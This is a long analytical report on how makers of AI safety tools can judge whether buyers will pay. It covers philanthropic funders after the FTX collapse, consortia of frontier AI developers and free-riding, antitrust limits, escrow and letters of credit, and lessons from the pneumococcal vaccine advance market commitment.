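For a few months in 2022, the FTX Future Fund was one of the most generous AI safety funders in the world. It began in February to make grants for Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It aimed to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, for work on AI safety and other long-term risks. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*.

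In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which didn't have enough to repay them. Bankman-Fried had secretly used their deposits to support his trading firm, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the fund's staff resigned the same day and said they would be unable to honour many grants they had promised. Korbinian Kettnaker, who was relying on one of those grants, had to leave his PhD programme at Cambridge. We found no published total for the unpaid promises.

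Grantees who had already received their money also risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a failed company recover some earlier payments, so that creditors share the losses more fairly. They can often reclaim payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing and, in some circumstances, gifts made in the two years before it. Kitco's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) reports that in February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its donations to return them by the end of the month and threatened legal action.

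Some of the larger recipients returned money. Effective Ventures, which ran several charities in the effective altruism movement, agreed in 2023 to return about $22.5 million. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, gave back everything it had received from FTX, according to *BERI returns all FTX funds*. A settlement document quoted in *Habryka's Quick takes* said that suing many of the smaller, indirect recipients would have cost more than it was worth. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that grantees who hadn't been sued by then and hadn't agreed to extend the deadline should be safe.

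A company that had sold FTX a working tool at a fair price would have been in a better position than these grantees. Because it had given equal value for the money, it would have had a strong defence against having to return it, though a payment made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy might still have been at risk. If FTX hadn't paid, the company could have claimed as a creditor. FTX's creditors eventually recovered far more than expected, but most waited until 2025, and a start-up that was counting on the money in November 2022 would probably have closed before then. If the company had signed its contract with the FTX Foundation, a separate charity, it might have had a claim only against that charity, whose main donors had just lost their fortunes.

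A funder with all its money in one company can fail as quickly as that company, however sincere its staff are. The Future Fund lasted nine months, so a tool maker with a three-year project would have been at most a quarter of the way through when the fund closed. Most AI fortunes don't involve fraud, and the OpenAI Foundation owns shares in a real business, but relying on one company still carries this risk.

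### Depending on a few people

A private funder's independence also allows a very small number of people to change its strategy. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several small fields, including the welfare of wild animals and digital minds. Researchers in those fields had no legislature to lobby and few other large donors to approach. The Gates Foundation had three trustees in 2019, and its 2025 accounts refer to one. The foundation's guarantees are contracts, so they bind it whoever is in charge, and some current ones run until 2031.

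AI safety funders try to move money to wherever it seems to do the most good, so their strategies can change quickly. A funder that signed a $40 million contract for interpretability tools and then lost interest would still owe the money, but the tool maker would need an outside judge, as it would with a safety institute.

A philanthropic funder seems more likely to pay than almost any public buyer if there is such a judge, a signed contract and enough cash or bonds to cover the price. The tool maker could then reasonably put the probability of payment well above the 73% it needs. A funder with a large endowment would justify that confidence without special arrangements, and Good Ventures could justify it by signing the contract itself and reserving the money. Without a contract, the GiveWell figures are a better guide to whether a funder will pay than the donors' wealth, and the tool maker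 shouldn't start work.

The OpenAI Foundation could afford the tool most easily of the four AI safety funders, but it has an unusual reason to want the tool to fail. If an audit found a serious flaw in OpenAI's models and the company's value fell by 1%, the foundation's $130 billion stake would lose $1.3 billion, more than 30 times the price of the tool. When OpenAI restructured, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Its promise to buy would be more credible for a tool that protects against other companies' AI systems, such as a monitor for attacks by AI agents, than for an audit of OpenAI's own models.

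## Consortia of frontier developers as buyers

Frontier developers are the obvious customers for safety tools, since they would use them on their own models and can easily afford them. In 2025 Tech Policy Press put the leading AI companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each, so the $40 million payment in the base example would be about 0.2% of the lower figure. As with an insurer, no legislature has to approve the purchase, and a tool maker with a signed contract can sue for lost profit. If several developers formed a consortium to buy the tool, each would pay only part of the price, but each would also have a reason to let the others pay.

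### Why a tool maker might doubt them

Like AISI, a frontier developer can often build the tool itself, and its researchers can look inside its models without asking anyone's permission. A developer that promised $8 million towards an interpretability audit, but could copy the method for $3 million, would save $5 million by finding a reason not to pay. Developers can also test one another's models instead of hiring an outsider. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025, and Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wants competing laboratories to do it before each release.

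Competition makes it harder for developers to buy a tool together. An auditor that worked for five developers would have access to the internals of five competing models, so each developer might worry about leaks. Each would also want the acceptance test to suit its own models. If one model failed an audit that the others passed, rival developers would tell customers, so the developer that expects to do worst has the most to gain from delaying the tool.

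Developers also change their plans quickly. A government department usually has to wait for a budget or an election to change its plans, but a company can close a research team at any time.

### Who pays if somebody leaves

Suppose five developers each value a tool that costs $40 million at $12 million. Together they value it at $60 million, so they should buy it. Split equally, the cost is $8 million each, so each gains $4 million. If one developer leaves, the other four each pay $10 million and still gain $2 million. If a second leaves, the remaining three would each have to pay $13.3 million, which is more than the tool is worth to them, so they would not buy it.

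If the benefits also reach companies that don't pay, each member has an incentive to leave and free-ride on the others. It would get $12 million of benefit without paying, three times what it gains by staying. The purchase can still go ahead if one member leaves, so each can assume the others will manage without it. If two members leave on that assumption, nobody gets the tool.

If the five members have to decide at the same moment whether to stay, without knowing what the others will do, the tool maker might collect its money only about 19% of the time, against the 73% it needs. This assumes each member stays with a probability of one half, the only way for all five to behave alike, give the purchase some chance and have no reason to change their minds. A member who leaves then gains $12 million if the other four all stay, which happens one time in 16. A member who stays gains $4 million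 one time in 16, when the other four all stay, and $2 million four times in 16, when exactly three of them do. Both choices are worth $0.75 million on average. The purchase needs at least four members to stay, which happens only 6 times in 32. Real companies would talk first and might settle on four payers, but they would still have to agree on which company benefits without paying.

Google and Meta might not join an industry agreement. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the "Paris call", which commits them to allow some independent testing of their models. Google and Meta did not sign. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety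 Body By Early 2027* (2026).

A consortium can remove much of the temptation by licensing the tool only to members that pay. A developer that leaves then gives up something worth $12 million to save $8 million. It would still gain a little from its rivals' audits, because a scandal at one AI company hurts the others, but it couldn't audit its own models.

### Why a small group helps

Sahm (2015), in *Advance-Purchase Financing of Projects with Few Buyers*, modelled a seller that must raise a fixed sum before it can start production. The seller first takes orders at an advance price, which buyers pay immediately. If the orders cover the sum, the seller makes the product, delivers it to the early buyers and offers it to everyone else at a second price. If they fall short, the seller refunds the early buyers. Each buyer alone knows how much it values the product.

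A developer has a reason to order early because its order might be the "pivotal" one that completes the sum the tool maker needs. Suppose a developer can order a licence now for $8 million or wait and perhaps buy it later for $5 million. The tool maker has an 80% chance of reaching its target if this developer orders early and a 50% chance if it waits. A developer that values the licence at $12 million gains an average of $3.2 million by ordering early (80% of $4 million) and $3.5 million by waiting (50% of $7 million), so it waits. If it values the licence at $16 million, it gains an average of $6.4 million by ordering early and $5.5 million by waiting, so it orders early.

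With 20 potential buyers, a single order matters less. If the two probabilities were 80% and 75%, even the keener developer would wait. Sahm finds that as the number of buyers grows, free-riding gets worse and the extra amount a seller can charge for early orders shrinks towards zero. A handful of frontier developers is therefore a better group to approach than hundreds of companies that use AI. He also finds that advance orders can finance some projects that are too expensive for ordinary loans or investors, because the orders show whether enough buyers want the product before anyone spends the money.

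The tool maker could try to make every developer pivotal by agreeing to start only if all five sign. The fifth might not believe this, because once four had signed, they and the tool maker would all gain by going ahead at $10 million each. Sahm excludes such conditions from his model for much the same reason: a seller won't refuse orders that cover its costs.

The model assumes better conditions for a tool maker than a real consortium would offer. In the model, the seller sets a price that buyers can only accept or refuse, which Sahm concedes is debatable when there are few buyers. The product always works, and early buyers pay when they order, so none of them can back out three years later.

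### Fixed shares or joint liability

The tool maker needs to know who owes the rest if a member stops paying. With fixed shares, each member owes $8 million whatever the others do. With joint liability, each owes the whole $40 million, and the tool maker can collect it from any member that still has the money. A member that pays more than its share can try to recover the difference from the others.

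Joint liability is better for the tool maker, but a developer is unlikely to risk a $40 million bill for a tool it values at $12 million. The members could instead agree to cover one another's shares up to $12 million each.

| Members that pay | Fixed shares of $8 million | Shares that can rise to $12 million | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
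| Four | $32 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Three | $24 million | $36 million | $40 million |
| Two | $16 million | $24 million | $40 million |

A working tool has to bring in about $30.4 million to justify the investment. If members' shares are fixed, the tool maker can still reach that amount after losing one member, but not two. If each share can rise to $12 million, it can lose two members and still reach that amount, without any member paying more than the tool is worth to that member.

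Suppose each member has a 90% chance of paying, whatever the others do. The tool maker then collects an average of $36 million with fixed shares and $39.6 million with the higher limit. If the contract releases everyone when one member leaves, the tool maker has only a 59% chance of collecting, because all five must pay, and it shouldn't invest. A tool maker should check the contract for such a clause first.

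Those averages assume that members' troubles are unrelated. A crash in AI stocks, or a new kind of model that the tool can't examine, would tempt all five to leave at once, and only prepaid shares would give much protection against that.

### What the developers have set up so far

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to a consortium of frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its *Our mission* page describes it as a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and similar bodies. Its members fund it through fees and appoint its board. The Forum could sign a purchase contract in its own name, but its members wouldn't normally be liable for its debts, so a tool maker that sued it for breach of contract and won could collect only what the Forum had.

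The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The $40 million payment would take more than 13 years of revenue at the 2025 level. Several of the board members work in policy, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy, and they would probably need approval from someone else at their companies before agreeing to such a purchase.

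The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which has awarded most of its money. The Forum's founders and several philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, set up the $12 million fund in October 2023. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and a little over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, from more than 100 proposals. The remaining money, at most $2.8 million, is reserved for narrow research projects on urgent problems, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund's size overstates how much the developers have been willing to pay because it includes the philanthropists' contributions, which the annual report doesn't list separately.

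The second round took about a year, from the fund's call for proposals in late 2024 to the grants in November 2025. In June 2025, the Meridian Institute, the independent body that managed the fund, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. A tool maker that contracts with an intermediary should find out who takes on the contract if the intermediary closes.

Some of the grants did produce safety tools. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote 322 questions that test whether an AI model can help with laboratory work on viruses, which are now available to safety teams, regulators and academics. Nemesys Insights developed about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help with bacterial weapons. Grants are a sensible way to pay for tests that many organisations should be able to use. If the makers had relied on promised future sales, they would have had to withhold the tests from anyone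 who hadn't paid.

A bigger fund might act more like a buyer. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a shared assessment fund, which the Forum could help start. Each company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, so four of the smallest contributions would cover the $40 million tool. The fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the assessors. The proposal is modeled on TÜV, a German system of independent inspection that began after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect boilers.

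The proposal would move assessors to a different AI company after a set period to keep them independent. A tool maker that carried out its own audits might therefore lose a good customer just as the work became profitable, although it could still license the method to the next assessor. We found no developer that had agreed to pay into the fund.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. OpenAI confirmed the talks in September 2026, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body is modelled on the industry regulator that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. As of early December 2026, we had found no confirmation that it had started work.

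A Chinese summary of that report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the body's planned tasks include supporting outside testing before a model's release and setting rules for reporting incidents and qualifications for auditors. A body that approves auditors could create steady demand for the tools auditors use, but the reports don't mention any money for buying tools. If the three founders split the cost of the $40 million tool equally, each would pay $13.3 million, more than the tool is worth to each of them in the earlier example.

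### What developers' promises have been worth

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed a year later. The commitments included attacking their own models to find weaknesses and guarding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

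The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The other ten companies averaged 41%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The companies did well where keeping the promise also helped their business. All 16 published what their models could do, for example, which helps to sell them. On the security of model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes can't add up to that.)

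OpenAI's 83% score doesn't measure how likely it is to pay a supplier. The companies hadn't promised to publish most of the evidence, so a company that scored zero on a commitment may have kept it without disclosing that. Companies also earned points for things they might have done anyway, and some commitments, such as advancing AI safety research, were worded so loosely that almost any effort would count. A purchase contract could instead set a single test, such as whether the audit found eight of ten planted behaviours, and a sum the buyer owes if it did.

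A promise that includes a number can still be vague. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 both of its leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. It was also unclear how to calculate the 20%. The researchers could resign in protest, but no contract entitled them to the computing power. A tool maker with a signed contract would at least have a claim for damages if the buyer broke it.

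Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was to pause the development of more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This looks like time inconsistency, because the pledge was easy to make while a pause was a distant possibility and harder to keep once rivals were close. Anthropic made the change openly, and it was free to do so because it had written the policy itself. It would need the tool maker's consent to change a purchase contract.

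Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, agreeing with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and a court can't enforce it. Although it may increase demand for audits, a tool maker can't treat it as a purchase order, because it doesn't commit any money to tool makers and a developer might satisfy it with an auditor who uses no new tools.

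Frontier developers sign contracts for things that don't exist yet when their business needs them. In May 2023, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a fusion power plant that the start-up Helion hoped to have running in 2028, although nobody had built one before. Microsoft will need electricity in 2028 even if its strategy changes. A tool maker should ask whether a developer needs its tool as much, perhaps because a regulator or a large customer requires it.

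### Companies that bought carbon removal together

Google and Meta have already joined other companies in committing to buy something years ahead, though not for AI safety. In April 2022 Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta joined the payments company Stripe, the e-commerce company Shopify and the consultancy McKinsey in pledging $925 million for carbon removal by 2030. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* puts all spending on it before 2022 at $30 million, so there was hardly any market at the time. The companies made the pledge through Frontier, an organisation owned by Stripe and unconnected to the Frontier Model Forum. Frontier is an ordinary advance purchase commitment because its members pay the full price, although the post calls it an advance market commitment.

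Each member decides how much to spend, and Frontier's staff combine the budgets, assess suppliers and arrange two kinds of contract. A company with an early idea gets a prepurchase, typically around $500,000 in advance, which the members lose if the idea fails. A company that is ready to expand can get an offtake agreement, a binding promise to buy a stated number of tonnes at an agreed price after delivery. The supplier can show the agreement to a lender, but it has to finance the work until it delivers.

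Frontier arranged its first offtake agreement in May 2023. Its members promised Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030, or about $470 a tonne. As with the contraceptive implants, the large contract went to a company with an existing product. Charm turns plant waste into oil and pumps it underground, and it had already sold and delivered small amounts of carbon removal.

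Deliveries have been slow. Most of the tonnes aren't due until the second half of the decade, and some suppliers have had setbacks. CarbonCapture, which had a $20 million contract, abandoned its planned site in Wyoming in 2024 because data centres and other users were competing for the same clean electricity. The members don't pay for undelivered tonnes, so delays mostly hurt the supplier.

The group kept buying in 2025, when many companies had lost enthusiasm for climate promises. In July it arranged a $41 million contract with Arbor for 116,000 tonnes, and in the autumn it arranged one with NULIFE for about $44 million. By the end of the year, its announced offtake agreements totaled roughly $600 million. We found no complete list of purchases for 2026 and no figures for what each member has paid, so a member could have cut back without outsiders noticing. The largest bills are also still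 to come. So far, the group's record is good evidence that companies will sign such contracts together, but only modest evidence that they will pay.

Frontier also avoids much of the free-rider problem. Everyone benefits from a cooler climate, but only members that pay can count the tonnes towards their own climate targets. If a member leaves, the others can buy fewer tonnes at the same price. AI developers can't buy part of an interpretability method, so if one left a consortium, the others would have to pay more to get it. They could instead order finished audits, say eight each at $1 million per audit. If one developer then left, the tool maker would lose $8 million in sales, but the others would pay the same price per audit.

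### Antitrust limits on buying together

Frontier's founders come from several industries, whereas frontier AI developers compete directly with one another and together account for nearly all the demand for audits of frontier models. Antitrust law therefore restricts what these developers can agree to.

Antitrust law protects sellers as well as consumers. In Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar (1948), three Californian sugar refiners had agreed to pay farmers the same price for beets. The US Supreme Court held that such an agreement was illegal. Five developers that secretly agreed never to pay more than $200,000 for an audit would have a similar legal problem. American courts are more tolerant of companies that openly place a joint order to save money or to obtain something none would buy alone, and they weigh the order's benefits against its harm to competition. A joint purchase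 that creates a new tool should be easier to defend than one that only lowers the price of an existing tool.

A 1969 lawsuit about car pollution is an even closer warning. The US Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, or for outsiders' patents on them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a ban on such agreements. A consortium that chose one audit and barred its members from using a better one would invite the same accusation.

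Official guidance offers a consortium little assurance that buying jointly would comply with competition law. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat joint purchasing as unlikely to cause concern if the buyers' combined share is no more than 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The leading frontier developers' combined share would be far above that. Their purchase could still be legal, but lawyers would have to examine the details.

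An antitrust exemption seems unlikely for now. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. According to Fladgate, Ferguson is concerned that coordination could entrench the few companies already at the frontier.

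A consortium wary of antitrust law would leave each member free to build its own tool, buy a rival tool and decide when to release its models. Members wouldn't need to tell one another their release dates or what they pay for other tools. Tech Policy Press recommends that an independent non-profit run its proposed fund, partly for antitrust reasons, and cites Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. That precedent is weaker now that the developers' own association runs the AI Safety Fund. The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter can take months and doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

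A member that regrets the purchase can also use antitrust concerns as a respectable excuse to stop paying. The tool maker should see the consortium's legal advice before starting work, and the contract should require the other members to keep paying their shares if one has to withdraw.

### Starting with one developer

If all five developers sign contracts themselves, accept shares that can rise to $12 million and leave the acceptance test to an outsider, the $40 million promise is reliable enough to justify a tool maker spending $10 million. Getting five competitors to agree to those terms could take longer than building the tool. An announcement from the Forum, or from a group of developers, that it wants to buy isn't enough to justify the spending.

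It would be quicker to find a smaller tool that one developer wants enough to buy alone. Suppose a tool costs $2 million to develop, and a developer that values it at $12 million promises to pay $8 million. That developer needs no partners, which avoids the problems of free-riding and joint purchasing. As with an insurer's promise, the developer's promise is much easier to rely on if the tool takes one year to build instead of three. If the contract allows it, the tool maker can then sell the tool to the other four developers.

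## Escrow, guarantees and independent judges as backing for a promise

A buyer can fail to pay for a working safety tool because it has run out of money, it has changed its mind, or someone wrongly decides that the tool failed its test. Each problem needs its own remedy, since a tool maker can still go unpaid if a biased judge never releases the money in escrow, or if the test is perfect but the buyer is bankrupt.

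### Making sure the money is there

Escrow is the most direct way to ensure the money is there when payment is due. In the base example, the buyer would deposit $40 million with a bank when signing the contract. The bank would pay the tool maker if the tool passed its test by a set date, and otherwise return the money to the buyer. The tester's certificate alone should be enough to release the payment, because a buyer who also had to sign could withhold the signature as a bargaining tactic.

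Setting the money aside in safe assets lowers the buyer's returns. In July, IFC, the World Bank's private investment arm, sold very safe five-year dollar bonds that pay 4.25% a year (IFC, 2026). A foundation that expects 9.25% from its endowment would give up five percentage points a year by holding money in such bonds. On $40 million over three years, it would give up about $6.3 million, whether or not the tool worked.

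Raising the price looks cheaper than backing the promise. A tool maker that thought the promise had an 85% chance of surviving each year wanted $46.4 million instead of $40 million. The buyer pays the extra $6.4 million only if the tool succeeds, so with even odds of success the expected extra cost is $3.2 million.

But escrow also lets the buyer offer a lower price. A tool maker that is sure of payment needs only $30.4 million for a working tool. Holding that sum for three years costs the buyer $4.8 million in lost returns, and paying it half the time costs $15.2 million on average, for a total of $20 million. A buyer that keeps its word pays $23.2 million on average under the unsecured promise of $46.4 million. An unsecured promise is cheaper than escrow only if the tool maker puts the chance of payment above about 73%, or if the buyer's other investments are doing very well.

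A letter of credit can avoid most of the lost returns. It is a bank's own promise to pay the tool maker when the bank receives certain documents, such as the tester's certificate. The bank then collects the money from the buyer. The bank checks the documents, not the tool, so it can't refuse to pay because the buyer is unhappy or short of cash. English and American courts rarely stop such a payment except for fraud.

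| Illustrative case | Price of a working tool | Cost of the backing | Average total cost to a buyer that keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured, 61% chance of payment | $46.4 million | None | $23.2 million |
| Unsecured, 73% chance of payment | $40.0 million | None | $20.0 million |
| Escrow, losing 5 points of yield | $30.4 million | $4.8 million | $20.0 million |
| Escrow, losing 10 points of yield | $30.4 million | $10.1 million | $25.3 million |
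| Letter of credit, at an assumed fee of 1% a year | $30.4 million | $0.9 million | $16.1 million |

Banks offer cheap letters of credit to customers they trust. A foundation with a large endowment could get one easily, but a trade association with a few million dollars of revenue might have to deposit the whole sum as security, which would tie up as much money as escrow and add a fee. Many letters expire after a year unless the bank renews them, so the tool maker should have the right to draw the money into escrow if the bank decides not to renew.

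A guarantor, such as a parent company, promises to pay if the buyer doesn't. A guarantee is usually weaker than a letter of credit, because the guarantor can often refuse to pay for the same reasons as the buyer, such as a claim that the tool failed. The guarantor must also be able to absorb the loss. CGD considered how far the World Bank could commit to buying medical products before any country had ordered them. It suggested a ceiling tied to the Bank's profits, which averaged about $1.5 billion a year, so that the Bank could recover from any loss within a few years. An organisation with a yearly surplus of $4 million would need ten years to recover from paying out $40 million, so its guarantee for that amount shouldn't reassure a tool maker much.

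### Making it expensive to back out

A buyer that keeps the money may later prefer to spend it on something else, and the less it would owe for backing out, the more tempting that is. Rasmusen (2016), in *Why Use Requirement Contracts?*, compares a firm order with an option in a model where the buyer doesn't yet know how much it will want the product.

The interpretability audit is priced at $1 million and costs $100,000 to deliver. Under a firm order, a buyer that refuses an audit owes the tool maker $900,000 in lost profit. Refusing saves the buyer only $100,000, so it has no reason to refuse unless the audit is worth less than that to it. The tool maker makes the same profit either way.

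An option lets the buyer refuse and owe nothing, so the price per audit has to be higher than under a firm order. Suppose, ignoring the wait and the risk of failure, that the tool maker wants to recover its $6 million development cost from ten audits that each cost $100,000 to deliver. Under a firm order, it has to charge $700,000 per audit. If the buyer has only an even chance of using each option, the tool maker can expect to sell five audits and has to charge $1.3 million for each.

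Rasmusen points out that breaking a contract also takes lawyers and managers' time, and that some managers dislike doing it. A buyer with a firm order can therefore end up accepting audits that nobody wants. A cancellation charge reduces this waste because both sides know from the start what leaving would cost. The contract should present the charge as the price of a right to leave, since English and American courts can refuse to enforce a charge that merely punishes a breach.

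The tool maker also needs a quick way to collect. Rasmusen describes a 20-year coal contract that Tampa Electric, a Florida power company, signed in 1955. The suppliers spent $7.5 million on preparations, but just before the first delivery they refused to go ahead and claimed that the contract violated antitrust law. Tampa Electric lost in two courts before the Supreme Court ruled for it in 1961. By then it had relied for more than three years on a replacement contract with a maximum price of $8.80 a ton, compared with a minimum of $6.40 in the original.

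Arbitration can be faster than going to court. The two sides agree in advance to let private judges settle any dispute and to give up most rights of appeal. Courts in more than 170 countries will enforce the result under an international treaty. Arbitration isn't cheap, because the parties pay the arbitrators. If the buyer is an international organisation, the tool maker should check whether it has legal immunity and would waive it.

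### Giving a working tool a fair test

Even an honest judge will reject some good tools if the test is too small. Suppose an audit finds 90% of hidden behaviours, each independently of the others, and the contract requires it to find at least eight of ten planted ones. The audit will pass about 93% of the time. A poor audit that finds 60% of hidden behaviours will pass about 17% of the time.

A second attempt would raise the good audit's chance of passing to over 99%, but it would also raise the poor audit's to 31%. A larger test is fairer to both sides. If the audit has to find 40 of 50 planted behaviours, the good one passes 99% of the time and the poor one 0.2%. The extra work of planting 50 behaviours instead of ten costs little next to a $40 million payment.

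The judge should earn the same fee whatever the result and have no stake in the buyer, the tool maker or a rival. Both sides should have a say in choosing the judge, and the contract should name a replacement. The organisers of the pneumococcal vaccine commitment wrote unusually detailed rules of this kind and arranged financial backing and a way to settle disputes.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

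Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, ran the commitment. Donors pledged $1.5 billion in 2007: $635 million from Italy, $485 million from Britain, $200 million from Canada, $80 million from Russia, and $50 million each from Norway and the Gates Foundation, according to Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*.

Each donor signed a binding grant agreement with the World Bank and paid either on a fixed schedule or when the Bank asked. The Bank then contracted with Gavi to pay up to $1.5 billion towards eligible vaccines. It had to pay each sum once it was due from the donors, even if a donor paid late or not at all. Vaccine makers therefore didn't have to rely on, for example, an Italian government still supporting the scheme in 2015.

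The World Bank's backing of the $1.5 billion pneumococcal vaccine commitment worked more like a guarantee than like escrow, because the donors didn't have to hand over all the money at the start. They kept most of the returns they would have lost with full escrow. Few guarantors are as creditworthy as the World Bank, though, and a tool maker is unlikely to find one that will back a single safety tool.

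An independent assessment committee decided which vaccines qualified. Its charter, in Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), called for nine to eleven members, who served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Gavi, the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two manufacturers' associations chose them through a joint panel. Members with a conflict of interest had to declare it and could not vote. Decisions required the votes of two-thirds of the members present and were final.

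The specification set minimum standards. For example, a vaccine had to cover at least 60% of the serious infections in the target region, including three common strains, and require no more than three doses in a child's first year. The committee could change the specification only if it decided that no company could meet the standards before the offer ended, and it could never make them stricter. A company whose vaccine failed could apply again.

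That rule would suit safety tools because it lets a buyer drop a requirement that turns out to be impossible, but not raise the standard beyond what the tool maker has built. It doesn't help a buyer whose specification has become too easy or irrelevant, which is a bigger danger in AI than it was with a well-understood disease.

The supply contracts tied each company's share of the fund to the number of doses it promised to make available. A company that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, 15% of the annual target of 200 million, could collect 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It received $7 a dose at first, half of it from the fund. After about 64 million doses its share ran out, and it then received no more than $3.50 a dose, which Gavi and the countries using the vaccine paid. The contracts allowed increases for inflation.

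UNICEF, which bought the vaccines for Gavi, guaranteed much less than the headline sum suggests. Under the standard contract in Gavi's deed, UNICEF had to order at least 20% of a company's yearly commitment in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For the company that committed 30 million doses a year, the guarantee covered 13.5 million doses, less than 5% of the ten-year total, worth $94.5 million at the initial price. After the third year UNICEF didn't have to order anything. If UNICEF forecast lower demand, the company could offer fewer doses without penalty, although it had already paid for the factory.

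Gavi and the World Bank, acting together, could also suspend payments to a company if, for example, its vaccine lost its licence or the company became insolvent. They could do the same if they found an "irremediable dilution" in how far the scheme was meeting its objectives, and could cancel if they then saw no remedy. A company could reasonably worry about such vague wording, but it had some protection because both institutions had to agree and neither would have kept the unspent money. If any money remained at the end, the Bank had to consult the donors about what to do with it.

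The deed required three arbitrators in The Hague to settle any disputes between Gavi and the World Bank, under English law and with no appeal. Vaccine makers got their protection mainly from separate contracts with UNICEF.

### What the $1.5 billion achieved

In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, and they later agreed to more. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines, and yearly deliveries exceeded 160 million doses. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that more than 150 million children had received a vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The base price had by then fallen from $3.50 to $2.90 a dose.

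The donors and the World Bank therefore kept a large promise for a decade, through the financial crisis and several changes of government, which is encouraging evidence about the legal structure. But countries wanted the vaccine throughout, so donors never had to pay for something nobody used.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) thinks the money bought too little. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) objects that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. GSK and Pfizer received 82% of the fund, while the Serum Institute of India, whose cheaper vaccine qualified in 2019, was awarded 5%. MSF also says that GSK and Pfizer had expanded production only enough to meet their contracts, which led to shortages from 2012 to 2014 that delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

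Kremer and colleagues reply that the vaccine already on sale covered strains common in rich countries. They agree that the target vaccines, for strains found in poorer countries, were close to being developed. Those vaccines were in late trials, and the main task was to get companies to build enough capacity. On price, they argue that a donor loses far more if a company refuses to take part than if the donor overpays slightly. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal, though that 4% threshold depends on what else the donor could do with the savings. They concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less.

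It is harder to establish what would have happened without the commitment. *Advanced Market Commitments* (Navarro, 2019) surveys the critics. One of them, Jens Plahte, interviewed vaccine executives and concluded that the scheme had not prompted GSK or Pfizer to develop their vaccines. Another, Wilson, argued that UNICEF could have bought the same vaccines more cheaply through its ordinary purchasing.

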